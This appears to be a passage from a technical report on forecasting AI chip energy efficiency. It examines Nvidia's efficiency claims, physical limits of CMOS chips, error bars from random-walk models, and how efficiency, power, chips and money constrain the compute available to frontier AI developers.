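The gain at equal precision is much smaller. According to the chips' specifications, the B200 performs 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100. Epoch AI's figures for GB200 systems, which include the rest of the server, give a ratio of 1.76 for 8-bit operations. Using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers could double this to about 3.5. The remaining factor of seven must come from faster connections between chips, better software and the conditions Nvidia chose for the comparison.

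These equal-precision figures come from specifications. Independent power measurements would be better evidence, but the Green500 does not supply them, because its most efficient systems use older chips and its test uses 64-bit arithmetic.

In 2025, Nvidia announced that a rack of its next-generation Rubin chips would run 3.3 times as fast as a Blackwell rack in 8-bit arithmetic. Both racks contain the same number of processor dies (separate pieces of silicon), which are already close to the largest size that manufacturers can print. The newer manufacturing process fits about 1.4 times as many transistors into the same area. If clock speed also rises by a factor of 1.4, the total gain is about twofold. The rest of the announced gain probably requires giving more of the chip to low-precision circuits, so 16-bit speed should improve less than 8-bit speed.

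The 3.3-fold figure also describes speed. To get the gain in efficiency, one has to divide it by the increase in the rack's power.

NVIDIA now promotes both generations by their performance per watt in "agentic AI", where a model works through many steps and uses software tools. Companies often express such claims in tokens per watt. A token is a word or part of a word that a model processes, and "tokens per watt" normally means tokens per second per watt, which is the same as tokens per joule. It depends on three quantities:

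tokens per joule = FLOP per joule × utilization / FLOP per token

Better hardware and lower precision raise the first quantity. Software can raise utilization, for example by processing requests from many users together. A more efficient model needs fewer FLOP per token.

Suppose a new chip is 1.6 times as efficient at equal precision, its owner halves the precision, and new software raises utilization from 10% to 20%. Tokens per joule rise 6.4-fold, but the chip's efficiency at equal precision accounts for only a factor of 1.6. The old chip might also have run faster with the new software, in which case testing it only on the old software overstates the new chip's advantage.

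The result also depends on how quickly each user gets an answer. Serving more users at once usually saves energy per token but makes each of them wait longer. A manufacturer can compare chips at the response speed that most favors its new one. Tokens per joule can still be the right measure of a particular service's energy use, but forecasts in FLOP or H100-equivalents need the equal-precision figure.

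### How far conventional chips can improve

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B × T × ln 2 of heat, where k_B is the Boltzmann constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvins (27 °C), this minimum is 2.9e-21 joules.

The H100 uses about 7e-13 joules per 16-bit operation, about 250 million times the Landauer minimum for one bit. Conventional chips cannot close most of this gap because storing a bit reliably takes roughly 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, each operation switches many transistors, and charging the wires between them also takes energy.

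Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much improvement is possible. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. Their model adds the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

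They chose a range for each input in the best possible chip and used a computer to sample many combinations.

| Input | Range in the best possible chip | Chips in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules | 1e-16 to 1e-13 joules |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 of each | Not estimated |
| Wire capacitance per meter | 2e-11 to 2e-10 farads | 2e-10 farads |
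| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | About 240 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 volts |

The central estimate of the limit is 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. This converts the estimate to 2.9e14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, which implies about a two-thirds chance that the limit is between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

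At 29% growth a year, a 207-fold gain takes 21 years, so chips would reach the limit around 2043. They would reach it around 2037 if the limit is a 40-fold gain, or around 2049 if it is a 1,000-fold gain. At 40% growth a year, they would achieve the 207-fold gain around 2038. Physical limits alone therefore probably will not stop efficiency growth in the next ten years, although growth could slow well before chips reach them.

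Blackwell is still far below the predicted limit. The B200's 16-bit efficiency could improve about 130-fold before reaching it, and its 4-bit efficiency, now about 1e13 operations per joule, could improve 470-fold. The two figures differ because the efficiency of real chips has roughly doubled with each halving of precision, while in the model it quadruples. Designers may find extra savings at low precision, or the quadrupling assumed in the model may be too optimistic.

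Other assumptions are also optimistic. The model includes wires near the arithmetic circuits but not the much longer connections to memory. It also allows supply voltage to fall as low as 0.1 volts, while the IRDS projects 0.6. Wire energy is proportional to voltage squared, so a chip's wires use 36 times as much energy at 0.6 volts as at 0.1 volts.

The estimated limit applies only to conventional digital chips. It excludes optical connections, processors that compute inside their memory, and reversible computing, which recovers much of the energy that ordinary circuits release as heat. If one of these became practical, efficiency could exceed the limit.

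### A forecast that GPU progress would stop

Epoch AI's 2022 paper *Predicting GPU Performance* forecast that GPU speed would level off between 2027 and 2035. Its model used Epoch AI's dataset of 1,948 GPUs to predict speed from transistor size and the number of cores.

Epoch AI assumed that transistors would keep shrinking at the pace of the previous 15 years until they approached a hard limit of 0.7 nm. Designers would then add cores by using fewer transistors in each one, until that also reached a limit. It predicted median dates of 2030 and 2033 for the two limits, and a final speed between 1e14 and 1e15 FLOP/s in FP32 on ordinary cores.

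The forecast period has not yet begun, but several assumptions already look weak. The model used the number in each manufacturing generation's name as its measure of transistor size. Epoch AI found that these numbers once closely matched the smallest transistor dimension, but they no longer match actual dimensions. A 0.7 nm limit on that number therefore does not correspond to a clear physical limit.

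Miniaturization has also slowed. The IRDS now projects that half-pitch will reach 8 nm in 2033 instead of 2028. Slower shrinking would delay the model's plateau but also reduce the gains before it.

The bigger problem for AI forecasts is that the model left out tensor cores. With them, the H100 already performed nearly 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic in 2022, the year of the forecast. FP32 speed on ordinary cores could level off as predicted while AI chips continued to improve. The model also excluded three-dimensional chip designs and did not directly consider heat, so it does not forecast operations per joule.

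### A personal forecast for 2028

In late 2021, Jacob Cannell, who writes about the energy efficiency of brains and computers, gave a 65% chance that standard GPUs and similar chips would perform about 10 times as many operations per joule by 2028. He gave a 10% chance of a 100-fold gain. He thought a 10-fold gain would come from a factor of about two in manufacturing and five from better low-precision matrix circuits.

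An informal review in late 2025 estimated the gain so far at 2.9-fold in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and extrapolated it to about eightfold by 2028. An AI model, Claude, produced these figures, but the 16-bit gain is easy to check. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip in 2021, performs 0.78 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, and the B200 performs 2.25 trillion, or 2.9 times as many.

The extrapolation is less reliable because it depends on how one dates the chips. A 2.9-fold gain in four years is 30% a year, which would give a total gain of only about 6.4-fold by the end of 2028. Getting to eightfold requires assuming that the 2.9-fold gain took about three years.

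Whether Cannell's forecast comes true depends even more on numerical precision. Efficiency has already risen 13-fold from the A100's 16-bit arithmetic to the B200's 4-bit arithmetic, so by that comparison the forecast came true early. If precision is held at 16 bits, efficiency will probably fall short of the forecast. Cannell did not specify a precision, but his explanation mentions low-precision circuits, so he may have meant to count at least some of the gain from using fewer bits.

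### Why some forecasts held

The table leaves out the two limit estimates, which cannot be scored yet.

| Forecast | Promised or predicted | Result | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA goal, 2008 | 20 MW per exaflop/s on a machine built by 2015 | 19.1 MW in 2022 | Oak Ridge's submission to TOP500 |
| Kogge's panel, 2008 | 68 to 155 MW with 2015 technology | About 130 MW | Estimate from the Green500 trend |
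| AMD's 25x20, 2014 | 25-fold typical-use gain in six years | 31.7-fold | AMD |
| Koomey and Naffziger, 2015 | Peak efficiency doubles every 2.7 years | 2.9 years for servers up to 2016 | Koomey and Naffziger, from a standard benchmark |
| AMD's 30x25, 2021 | 30-fold weighted gain in five years | 38-fold | AMD |
| Cannell, 2021 | 65% chance of a 10-fold gain by 2028 | 2.9-fold by 2025 at 16 bits | Chip specifications |

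The two most accurate technical forecasts, by Kogge's panel and by Koomey and Naffziger, had short horizons and started from current products to estimate what known technology would deliver. DARPA's goal was based on what a facility could afford, and it required efficiency to grow more than twice as fast as it actually did.

AMD also promised very fast efficiency growth and achieved it, because it controlled the products and the measure. It could choose a measure that still had room for large gains, such as idle power in laptops or low-precision computation in AI. Companies also have little reason to announce targets they expect to miss, so their record of meeting targets is weaker evidence than it seems.

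Predictions that progress would stop were inaccurate when they assumed designers would keep using the same methods. Kogge's panel knew about GPUs but did not focus on them, and they provide most of Frontier's speed. In the early 2000s, the ITRS projected that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 study that put leakage below 2% of a processor's energy use, and they credit fin-shaped transistors with greatly reducing it.

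Forecasters who use a company's target to predict compute should first remove the gains from lower precision, lower idle power and software, then compare the rest with the 25% to 30% a year that chips have achieved at fixed precision. If the company does not publish enough detail for this, its target is better treated as evidence about its product plans than as a growth rate.

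## Setting error bars on an efficiency forecast

A forecaster who extended Koomey's law in 2000 would have assumed that efficiency doubles every 1.57 years. After 2000 it doubled about every 2.6 years, so the forecast would have been too high, with an error that grew quickly.

| Years after 2000 | Forecast gain | Gain at the slower rate | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 times | 3.8 times | 2.4 times |
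| 10 | 83 times | 14 times | 5.7 times |
| 20 | 6,800 times | 207 times | 33 times |

This backtest is slightly unfair because Koomey's doubling time of 1.57 years comes from data that run to 2009. With the pre-2000 doubling time of 1.6 years, the errors are factors of 5.3 after ten years and 28 after twenty. The 20-year comparison assumes that the slower rate lasted until 2020, and the Green500's growth of 31% a year up to 2023 supports that assumption.

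### Why the fitted line gave no warning

A confidence interval for the trend would have given the forecaster error bars that were far too narrow. Suppose the data had one machine for each year from 1946 to 2000, and the machines typically lay within a factor of two of the trend line. The usual regression formulas would then give a 90% interval of 1.54 to 1.61 years for the doubling time. That range changes a ten-year forecast by only about 10%.

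A prediction interval for a single new machine is wider because it allows for the scatter around the line. In this example, the interval after ten years runs from the forecast divided by 3.4 to the forecast multiplied by 3.4. By twenty years that factor has grown only to 3.5, while the actual error has grown from a factor of 5.7 to a factor of 33.

The regression assumes that the slope never changes and that every departure from the line is temporary, so a longer record only makes the estimate of the past slope more precise.

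Published intervals for AI hardware have the same weakness. Epoch AI estimated that FP32 efficiency doubles every 2.7 to 3.3 years by refitting its trend line to 1,000 random resamples of the chips in its dataset. Over ten years, the faster rate gives a 13-fold gain and the slower rate an 8-fold gain. That range shows how much the estimate depends on which existing chips are in the sample, but doesn't account for anything that might change after 2023.

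The fitted line in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* explains 96% of the variation in the logarithm of 16-bit efficiency among 18 top chips. Because the fit is so close, the usual formulas give a narrow interval for annual growth, roughly 49% to 62%. But between two chips in the series, the V100 of 2017 and the B300 of 2025, efficiency grew only 22% a year, so the interval excludes the growth rate of the most recent eight years.

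### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a model in which errors accumulate. They developed it for the cost of technologies, but it works the same way for efficiency:

log efficiency next year = log efficiency this year + average growth + random shock

The logarithms are natural, so an increase of 0.2 is a gain of about 22%. K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. A shock is permanent, unlike a departure from a fitted line, because each year's growth starts from where the last year ended.

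To forecast h years ahead, one starts from the latest value and adds h times the average of the past m yearly changes. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error in log efficiency is:

error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

The h term comes from future shocks, which add K² to the variance each year even if the forecaster knows the true average growth rate. The h²/m term comes from having to estimate that rate from m past changes. The average of those changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies any error in it by h, which multiplies the variance by h². Future shocks contribute more of the variance at short horizons, and the two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back.

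If K is known, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the forecast. Since the forecaster has to estimate K from the same m changes, Farmer and Lafond use Student's t distribution, which has wider tails. With m = 15, the interval extends 1.76 standard deviations on either side.

Real shocks are often correlated, with a good year more likely to follow another good year. Farmer and Lafond represent this by carrying a share θ (theta) of each year's shock into the next, which changes the formula to:

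error variance = K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0, this becomes the simpler formula. They found that θ = 0.63 best matched past forecast errors. The table shows the resulting 90% intervals for K = 0.2 and m = 15.

| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times either way | 1.4 times either way |
| 5 | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
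| 10 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| 20 | 11 times | 26 times |

At 40% growth a year, the central forecast is a 29-fold gain over ten years. If shocks are independent, the 90% interval runs from 7-fold to 120-fold, equivalent to steady growth of 21% to 62% a year.

### Tests on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting as if from a past date and checking the result against what followed. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies that included chemicals, solar panels and computer memory. Each used only the previous five yearly changes.

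With independent shocks, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Setting θ = 0.63 made it match the growth of the squared errors over all 20 years, apart from slightly low values in the first two years. The errors also followed the predicted distribution closely.

θ is less certain than this match suggests. Estimates from the individual technologies averaged about 0.25, which the tests rejected as too low to explain the errors. Some of the extra correlation may therefore reflect trend breaks, which occurred in the data but which the model does not represent separately.

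Progress tended to be slower than forecast at long horizons, although the bias was statistically detectable only beyond 11 years. Farmer and Lafond also excluded 13 technologies whose costs showed no significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would stall, so real forecasts may do worse than these hindcasts.

An earlier test compared different forecasting rules. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used data on 62 technologies to compare six formulas, including two well-known ones:

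- Moore's law, in its general form, has cost fall by a fixed percentage each year.
- Wright's law has cost fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Production of most technologies grows exponentially, which makes the two rules nearly equivalent. A formula that combined them fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. The errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining rules, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how erratic a technology's progress is than from refining the formula.

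Nagy and colleagues also found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew steadily, by about 0.025 for each year of forecast horizon. Using data up to 2009, they expected forecasts for solar electricity to have a typical error of about a factor of two in 2020 and a factor of five in 2030. These are average errors, so a 90% interval would be wider.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the random-walk method to Wright's law and tested it on 51 products. Wright's law again performed about as well as a simple time trend, even though its forecasts used the true future production figures, which someone forecasting chip efficiency would also have to predict. Wright's law is more useful for estimating what would happen if production grew unusually fast, provided that production causes the improvement.

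### Estimating K for AI chips

The value K = 0.2 is a reasonable starting point for AI chips, though the data are thin. Because new designs arrive at irregular intervals, we compare each gain with what the average growth rate would have produced over the same number of years. We then square the difference and divide by the number of years to put the results on a yearly basis.

The table does this for Nvidia's leading chips, using 16-bit efficiency on tensor cores. Efficiency grew by an average of 0.199 a year in log terms from the V100 to the B300.

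| Step | Years | Log gain | Log gain at the average rate | Squared difference per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.000 |
| A100 to H100 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.019 |
| H100 to B200 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| B200 to B300 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.087 |

The last column adds up to 0.108. Dividing by three, one less than the number of steps, gives K² = 0.036, so K is 0.19.

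With only four steps, adding or removing a single chip can change K greatly. Removing the B300 lowers K to 0.07, while adding an earlier chip, the P100 of 2016, raises it to 0.76. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) puts the P100 at 14.14 joules per trillion 16-bit operations, which makes the V100 almost six times as efficient after only one year. A forecaster who includes this step treats the introduction of tensor cores as an ordinary shock that could recur in any year, in either direction.

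Other technologies provide a check. Farmer and Lafond estimated K at 0.24 for the cost of transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for computer memory. They also found that K tends to be larger for technologies that improve faster:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × average yearly log improvement

For efficiency growth of 29% to 40% a year, this relation gives a K of 0.21 to 0.28. With K at 0.28, m = 15 and independent shocks, the ten-year interval widens from a factor of about 4 in either direction to a factor of about 7. The relation comes from costs, so it may not hold exactly for energy efficiency.

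The width of the interval also depends on the number of past changes, m. Tensor cores have a record of only eight years, and with m = 8 and K = 0.2 the ten-year interval spans a factor of about 6 in either direction. Farmer and Lafond found that errors shrank as m increased, up to 16 years, the longest window they tested widely. A longer record is therefore generally better, but not if it combines two different growth rates and the forecaster already knows the rate changed.

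For a forecast made in 2000, the method's 90% interval would have included the actual errors only with a large enough K. With 54 years of data, correlated shocks and K = 0.2, the interval would have been a factor of 4.7 either way after ten years and 11 after twenty, but the actual errors were factors of 5.7 and 33. The relation above gives K = 0.36 for a technology that doubles every 1.57 years, which would have widened the intervals to factors of 16 and 69, enough to include both errors.

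Some evidence also suggests that K = 0.2 is too cautious when no break occurs. The Green500's growth rate from 2013 to 2023 matched the rate Koomey had found for computers from 2000 to 2009. Under a random walk with K = 0.2, the ten-year gain would typically have differed from the earlier trend by a factor of two or more. But this is only one comparison, and the two records cover different kinds of machine.

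### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures how far one series may drift from its own trend, but it doesn't account for the chance that the forecaster chose the wrong series. Across all 102 GPUs in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, the doubling time of operations per watt ranges from 1.39 years for 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity to 5.19 years for 64-bit arithmetic on chips with few 64-bit cores. Over ten years, these rates give gains of 146-fold and 3.8-fold.

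A biased starting point is another problem. Roadmap forecasts of clock frequency were about 1.5 to 2.5 times too high after ten years in every edition from 2001 to 2013, so their errors did not average out. Widening the interval around such a forecast leaves its center too high. The forecaster should correct the center first and then add the random error.

The formula also assumes that average growth stays the same throughout the forecast. A forecaster can allow for a trend break by using a mixture, which assigns separate probabilities to continued growth and to a slowdown.

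If there is a 70% chance that efficiency keeps growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and a 30% chance that growth immediately slows to one doubling every four years, the weighted average of the ten-year gains is 22-fold. The faster rate, which Epoch AI found for leading chips and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also uses, gives a 29-fold gain. The slower rate, which is expected when voltage is fixed and only capacitance improves, gives a 5.7-fold gain.

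That average leaves out most of the uncertainty, because each scenario also has random shocks. The next table adds an error to both scenarios, using K = 0.2, m = 15 and independent shocks, and shows the effect of other probabilities.

| Chance of an immediate slowdown | Median ten-year gain | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 times | 7 to 120 times |
| 10% | 26 times | 4 to 120 times |
| 30% | 20 times | 2.4 to 100 times |
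| 50% | 13 times | 1.9 to 90 times |

Even a 10% chance of a slowdown substantially lowers the bottom of the interval but hardly moves the median. The exact probability therefore matters much more for planning around the low end than for making a central estimate.

These calculations use independent shocks without an explicit trend break because the higher value of θ probably already reflects some past breaks. Adding an explicit one would count part of the same risk twice.

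The mixture is still crude because a break could come later. A break after five years would give a central gain of 13-fold, between the two scenarios. The bottom of the interval may also be too low. At TSMC's recent pace, new manufacturing generations alone would improve efficiency by about 13% a year, or 3.4-fold over ten years. A forecaster who trusts that figure could raise the lower bound.

### How likely is another break?

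The record since 1946 has one clear, lasting slowdown in efficiency growth, around 2000. One slowdown in eight decades suggests a probability of about 12% for another in the next ten years, but a single event is very weak evidence of how often they happen. If slowdowns happen at random with a constant average frequency, the 90% interval for that probability runs from 0.6% to 45%.

The count is also debatable. Counting the arrival of tensor cores as a second break would give an interval of 4% to 54%. The calculation leaves out what engineers know about the present. Much of the recent growth came from gains that designers cannot repeat many times, such as lower precision, which is a reason to choose a probability above 12%. The 30% in the example is a judgment within both ranges, and nobody can tell from the data whether it is better than 20% or 40%.

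A forecaster may also miss a break that has already happened. Koomey and Naffziger reported the slowdown about 15 years after it began. Nvidia's 16-bit efficiency has grown less than 30% a year since 2017, so a forecaster who treats 40% annual growth as "no break" may already be using an outdated rate for work at fixed precision.

A break in the trend can also speed up progress. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of rocket launch costs, finds signs that since about 2010 costs have fallen more for a given increase in total payload than they did before. A fuller mixture for chips would include some chance of faster growth, which could come from reversible computing or another new technology, or from AI systems that speed up chip design.

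### Trends and mechanisms

The probability a forecaster gives to a break depends on how much they trust an argument about causes over a long record of steady growth. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model combination and adjustment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes these as two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the outside view predicts from what happened in similar cases, for example by extending a growth rate, while one taking the inside view predicts from a detailed understanding of how something works, such as what happens to leakage when voltage falls.

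One of Muehlhauser's examples is serial processor speed, which is how fast a processor performs steps that must follow one another. Decades of exponential growth suggested that it would keep rising, while the physics of transistors suggested that the trend would fail around 2005. The trend failed in 2004, for the expected reasons. Muehlhauser concludes that a well-informed inside view is probably best when the causes are well understood and few comparable cases exist.

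One reader of *Model Combination and Adjustment* replied that this "sounds like hindsight bias" and asked whether anyone had predicted the breakdown in advance. Engineers had, as the 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi shows. The 2000 edition of the ITRS also warned that problems with Dennard scaling would slow serial speed, but the 2001 edition still projected rising clock frequencies for another 15 years. A forecaster could have found the correct argument at the time, but would have had to trust it over projections published by the same industry.

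Serial speed is also easier to forecast from mechanisms than energy efficiency is, because designers found other ways to save energy after voltage stopped falling. A forecaster in 2000 who foresaw the end of voltage scaling and assumed that nothing would replace it would have predicted a 5.7-fold gain in efficiency over ten years, which was 2.5 times too low. Extrapolating the trend would still have produced a larger error, with a forecast 5.7 times too high.

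Averaging the logarithms of the two forecasts gives a 22-fold gain, which is 1.5 times too high but closer than either forecast alone. This is a single case, chosen with hindsight, and combining forecasts helps most when one happens to be too high and the other too low.

The choice is harder when the causes are poorly understood and no past case is very similar. For such questions, Muehlhauser contrasts the economist Robin Hanson, who favors outside views, with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who favors a "weak" inside view. Yudkowsky would trust a causal argument over an extrapolation if the argument offers a deeper explanation and the evidence strongly favors it. For example, he argued that because human thinking drove Moore's law, much faster minds should speed it up, however long the old trend had lasted. One reply was that people can disagree about whether the evidence is so one-sided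 and which side it favors.

Outside views have a similar problem, because people can disagree about which past cases are relevant. A forecaster could compare AI chips with all computers since 1946, computers since 2000, or only chips with tensor cores. Muehlhauser suggests using several comparisons, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result for specific knowledge about the case.

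Evidence from energy technologies supports keeping the adjustment small. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues in which projections from past data predicted costs better than experts did. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three.

Experts did better when Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked them to rate how complex a technology was and how much customization it needed, then used historical data to convert those ratings into rates of improvement. When the researchers checked the method on wind and solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

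For chips, the equivalent would be to ask engineers which sources of improvement remain and which are nearly used up, and to take the growth rates from the historical record. The mixture above works in roughly this way, with past data used to estimate the size of the shocks and the growth rate if the trend continues, and engineering knowledge used to choose the slower rate and help set its probability.

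### A short procedure

1. Choose the measure that matches the use of the forecast, and hold precision fixed unless the forecast treats changes in precision separately.
2. Start from the efficiency of chips on sale now, and estimate average growth from the years since the last known break.
3. Estimate K from the yearly changes. If there are fewer than about ten, use 0.2 to 0.3.
4. Calculate the interval from K, m and h. Use θ = 0.63 if the forecast has no separate break scenario, and independent shocks if it does.
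5. Give each break scenario a stated growth rate and probability, and show how the result changes with other probabilities.
6. Run the same method on data up to an earlier date, such as 2000 or 2015, and check whether the interval contains what happened next.

One easy mistake, even with this procedure, is to treat the annual percentage fall in energy per operation as the annual percentage growth in efficiency. *To Store or To Regenerate?* reports that energy per 16-bit operation fell about 31% a year, so efficiency grew about 45% a year. Using 31% as the growth rate would give a 15-fold gain over ten years instead of a 41-fold gain.

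Another mistake is to build the low end of a forecast by assuming a bad year every year. With K = 0.2, ten consecutive years that are each one standard deviation below average would leave efficiency a factor of 7.4 below trend. Independent shocks partly cancel, so a one-standard-deviation shortfall over the whole decade is only a factor of 1.9, before allowing for uncertainty about the average growth rate.

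Forecasters also sometimes set error bars by adding and subtracting the same percentage of the central estimate. But errors in a growing quantity compound, so an interval around a 29-fold gain should extend much further above it than below. If the percentage exceeds 100, the lower bound is a negative efficiency.

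## Converting efficiency into compute for frontier developers

From 2019 to 2025, the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year. About a third of that growth came from better energy efficiency and the rest from using more power. Extending the efficiency trend therefore gives only part of a compute forecast. The forecaster also has to judge how much power, money and chip supply developers will have, and which will run out first.

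### Splitting past growth into power and efficiency

Pilz and colleagues fitted separate trends to the speed, power and efficiency of these systems. The table gives the growth in power and in efficiency as shares of the growth in speed, all measured on a logarithmic scale.

| | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of log growth in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5 times | 0.92 | 100% |
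| Power | 2.0 times | 0.69 | 76% |
| Energy efficiency | 1.34 times | 0.29 | 32% |

The two shares add up to 108% because 2.0 × 1.34 is 2.68, not 2.5. Any one system's speed is exactly its power times its efficiency, and trends fitted to the same set of systems would also multiply exactly. Rounding explains only part of the gap. The rest probably comes from missing data, since the researchers did not know every property of every system and each trend may rest on a slightly different set. They also give a 13-month doubling time for power, which means power grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, and 1.9 × 1.34 is 2.5.

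The mismatch is small for one year but compounds. Over five years, multiplying the two separate rates gives 40% more compute than the measured trend in total speed. It is safer to start from that trend and use the separate rates only to divide it into its parts.

The number of chips in a leading system and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Since efficiency grew only 1.34-fold a year, the power used per chip must have risen by about 20% a year. More than a third of the gain in speed per chip therefore came from using more power. That part of the gain helps a developer who is short of chips but not one who is short of electricity.

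### Growth since 2024

Single sites have grown faster since then. The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports. These doubling times are equivalent to growth of 3.3 times and 2.3 times a year, so compute per watt grew by:

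3.3 / 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year

This matches the 40% a year that Epoch AI found for leading chips, but only weakly confirms it. Doubling times of 6.5 to 7.5 months for compute and 9.5 to 10.5 months for power would imply efficiency growth of anywhere from 26% to 63% a year, a range that includes every published estimate for AI hardware. The record holders also use different chips, so some of the change reflects which company was in the lead.

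Known plans imply slightly slower growth. Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of 760,000 H100s in late May 2026, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. That would be 2.7-fold growth a year, or a doubling about every eight months. Companies may announce larger sites before then, or finish the known ones late.

The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia began selling H100s in large numbers. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

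### Four different quantities

"AI compute" can mean the world's stock of chips, one developer's share of it, the largest site, or the largest training run. These quantities differ greatly in size and grow at different rates.

| Quantity | Latest dated estimate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide | 20 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 3.3 times since 2022 |
| OpenAI's fleet | 1.7 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | About 4 times since 2023 |
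| Largest site | 760,000 H100-equivalents, May 2026 | 3.3 times since August 2024 |
| Largest known training run | 5e26 FLOP, Grok 4, July 2025 | About 5 times since 2020 |

Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025 if operators take one quarter to install new chips, or 12 million if they take two. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the operating total. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half between them, with cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller AI companies using the rest.

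A leading developer's compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while if the developer takes a larger share. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their combined share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total.

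Growth in the world's total compute will slow even if growth in chip sales does not. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, and its annual growth will then approach 2.5-fold. A forecaster who extends the 3.3-fold rate for four years would overestimate the stock by a factor of almost three.

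The compute at the largest site is also a poor guide to total compute. In late 2025, the 13 large US data centers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held only about 15% of the H100-equivalents delivered worldwide.

### A test for the binding constraint

The compute that a developer can add in a year is the smallest of three products:

- budget × price-performance
- number of chips available × speed per chip
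- power available × energy efficiency

Few developers publish these numbers, but shortages of power, chips, and money should have different observable effects. If power is the constraint, chips pile up in warehouses, widening the gap between chips sold and chips running. If chips are the constraint, powered buildings stand partly empty and the price of computing rises. If money is the constraint, chips and power are both available and sellers have to lower their prices.

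Chip supply was probably the tightest limit in the first half of 2026. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI, which is hard to explain if customers lacked money. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. A company waiting for electricity would not have sped up like that. But CoreWeave is a single company, and higher rental prices show only that working compute is scarce, which could be due to a shortage of chips or powered sites.

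### Money and price-performance

Epoch AI divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. After inflation, performance per dollar rose 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. A forecaster who fitted a trend in mid-2024 would have concluded that performance per dollar had almost stopped improving.

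Part of the 49% comes from lower precision. The measure multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, using the precision that gives the highest result. It therefore counts Nvidia's GB300 as 1.5 times as fast as the GB200, based on 4-bit arithmetic, although the two are equally fast at 16 bits. Counting the GB300 as no faster than the GB200 lowers the fitted rate to about 40% a year. The longer-run rate is about 30%, so a rate between 30% and 40% seems reasonable for forecasts in H100-equivalents.

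The price also depends on the buyer. Google and Amazon get their own chips at close to manufacturing cost. At that cost, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but a customer who rents one also pays Google's margin.

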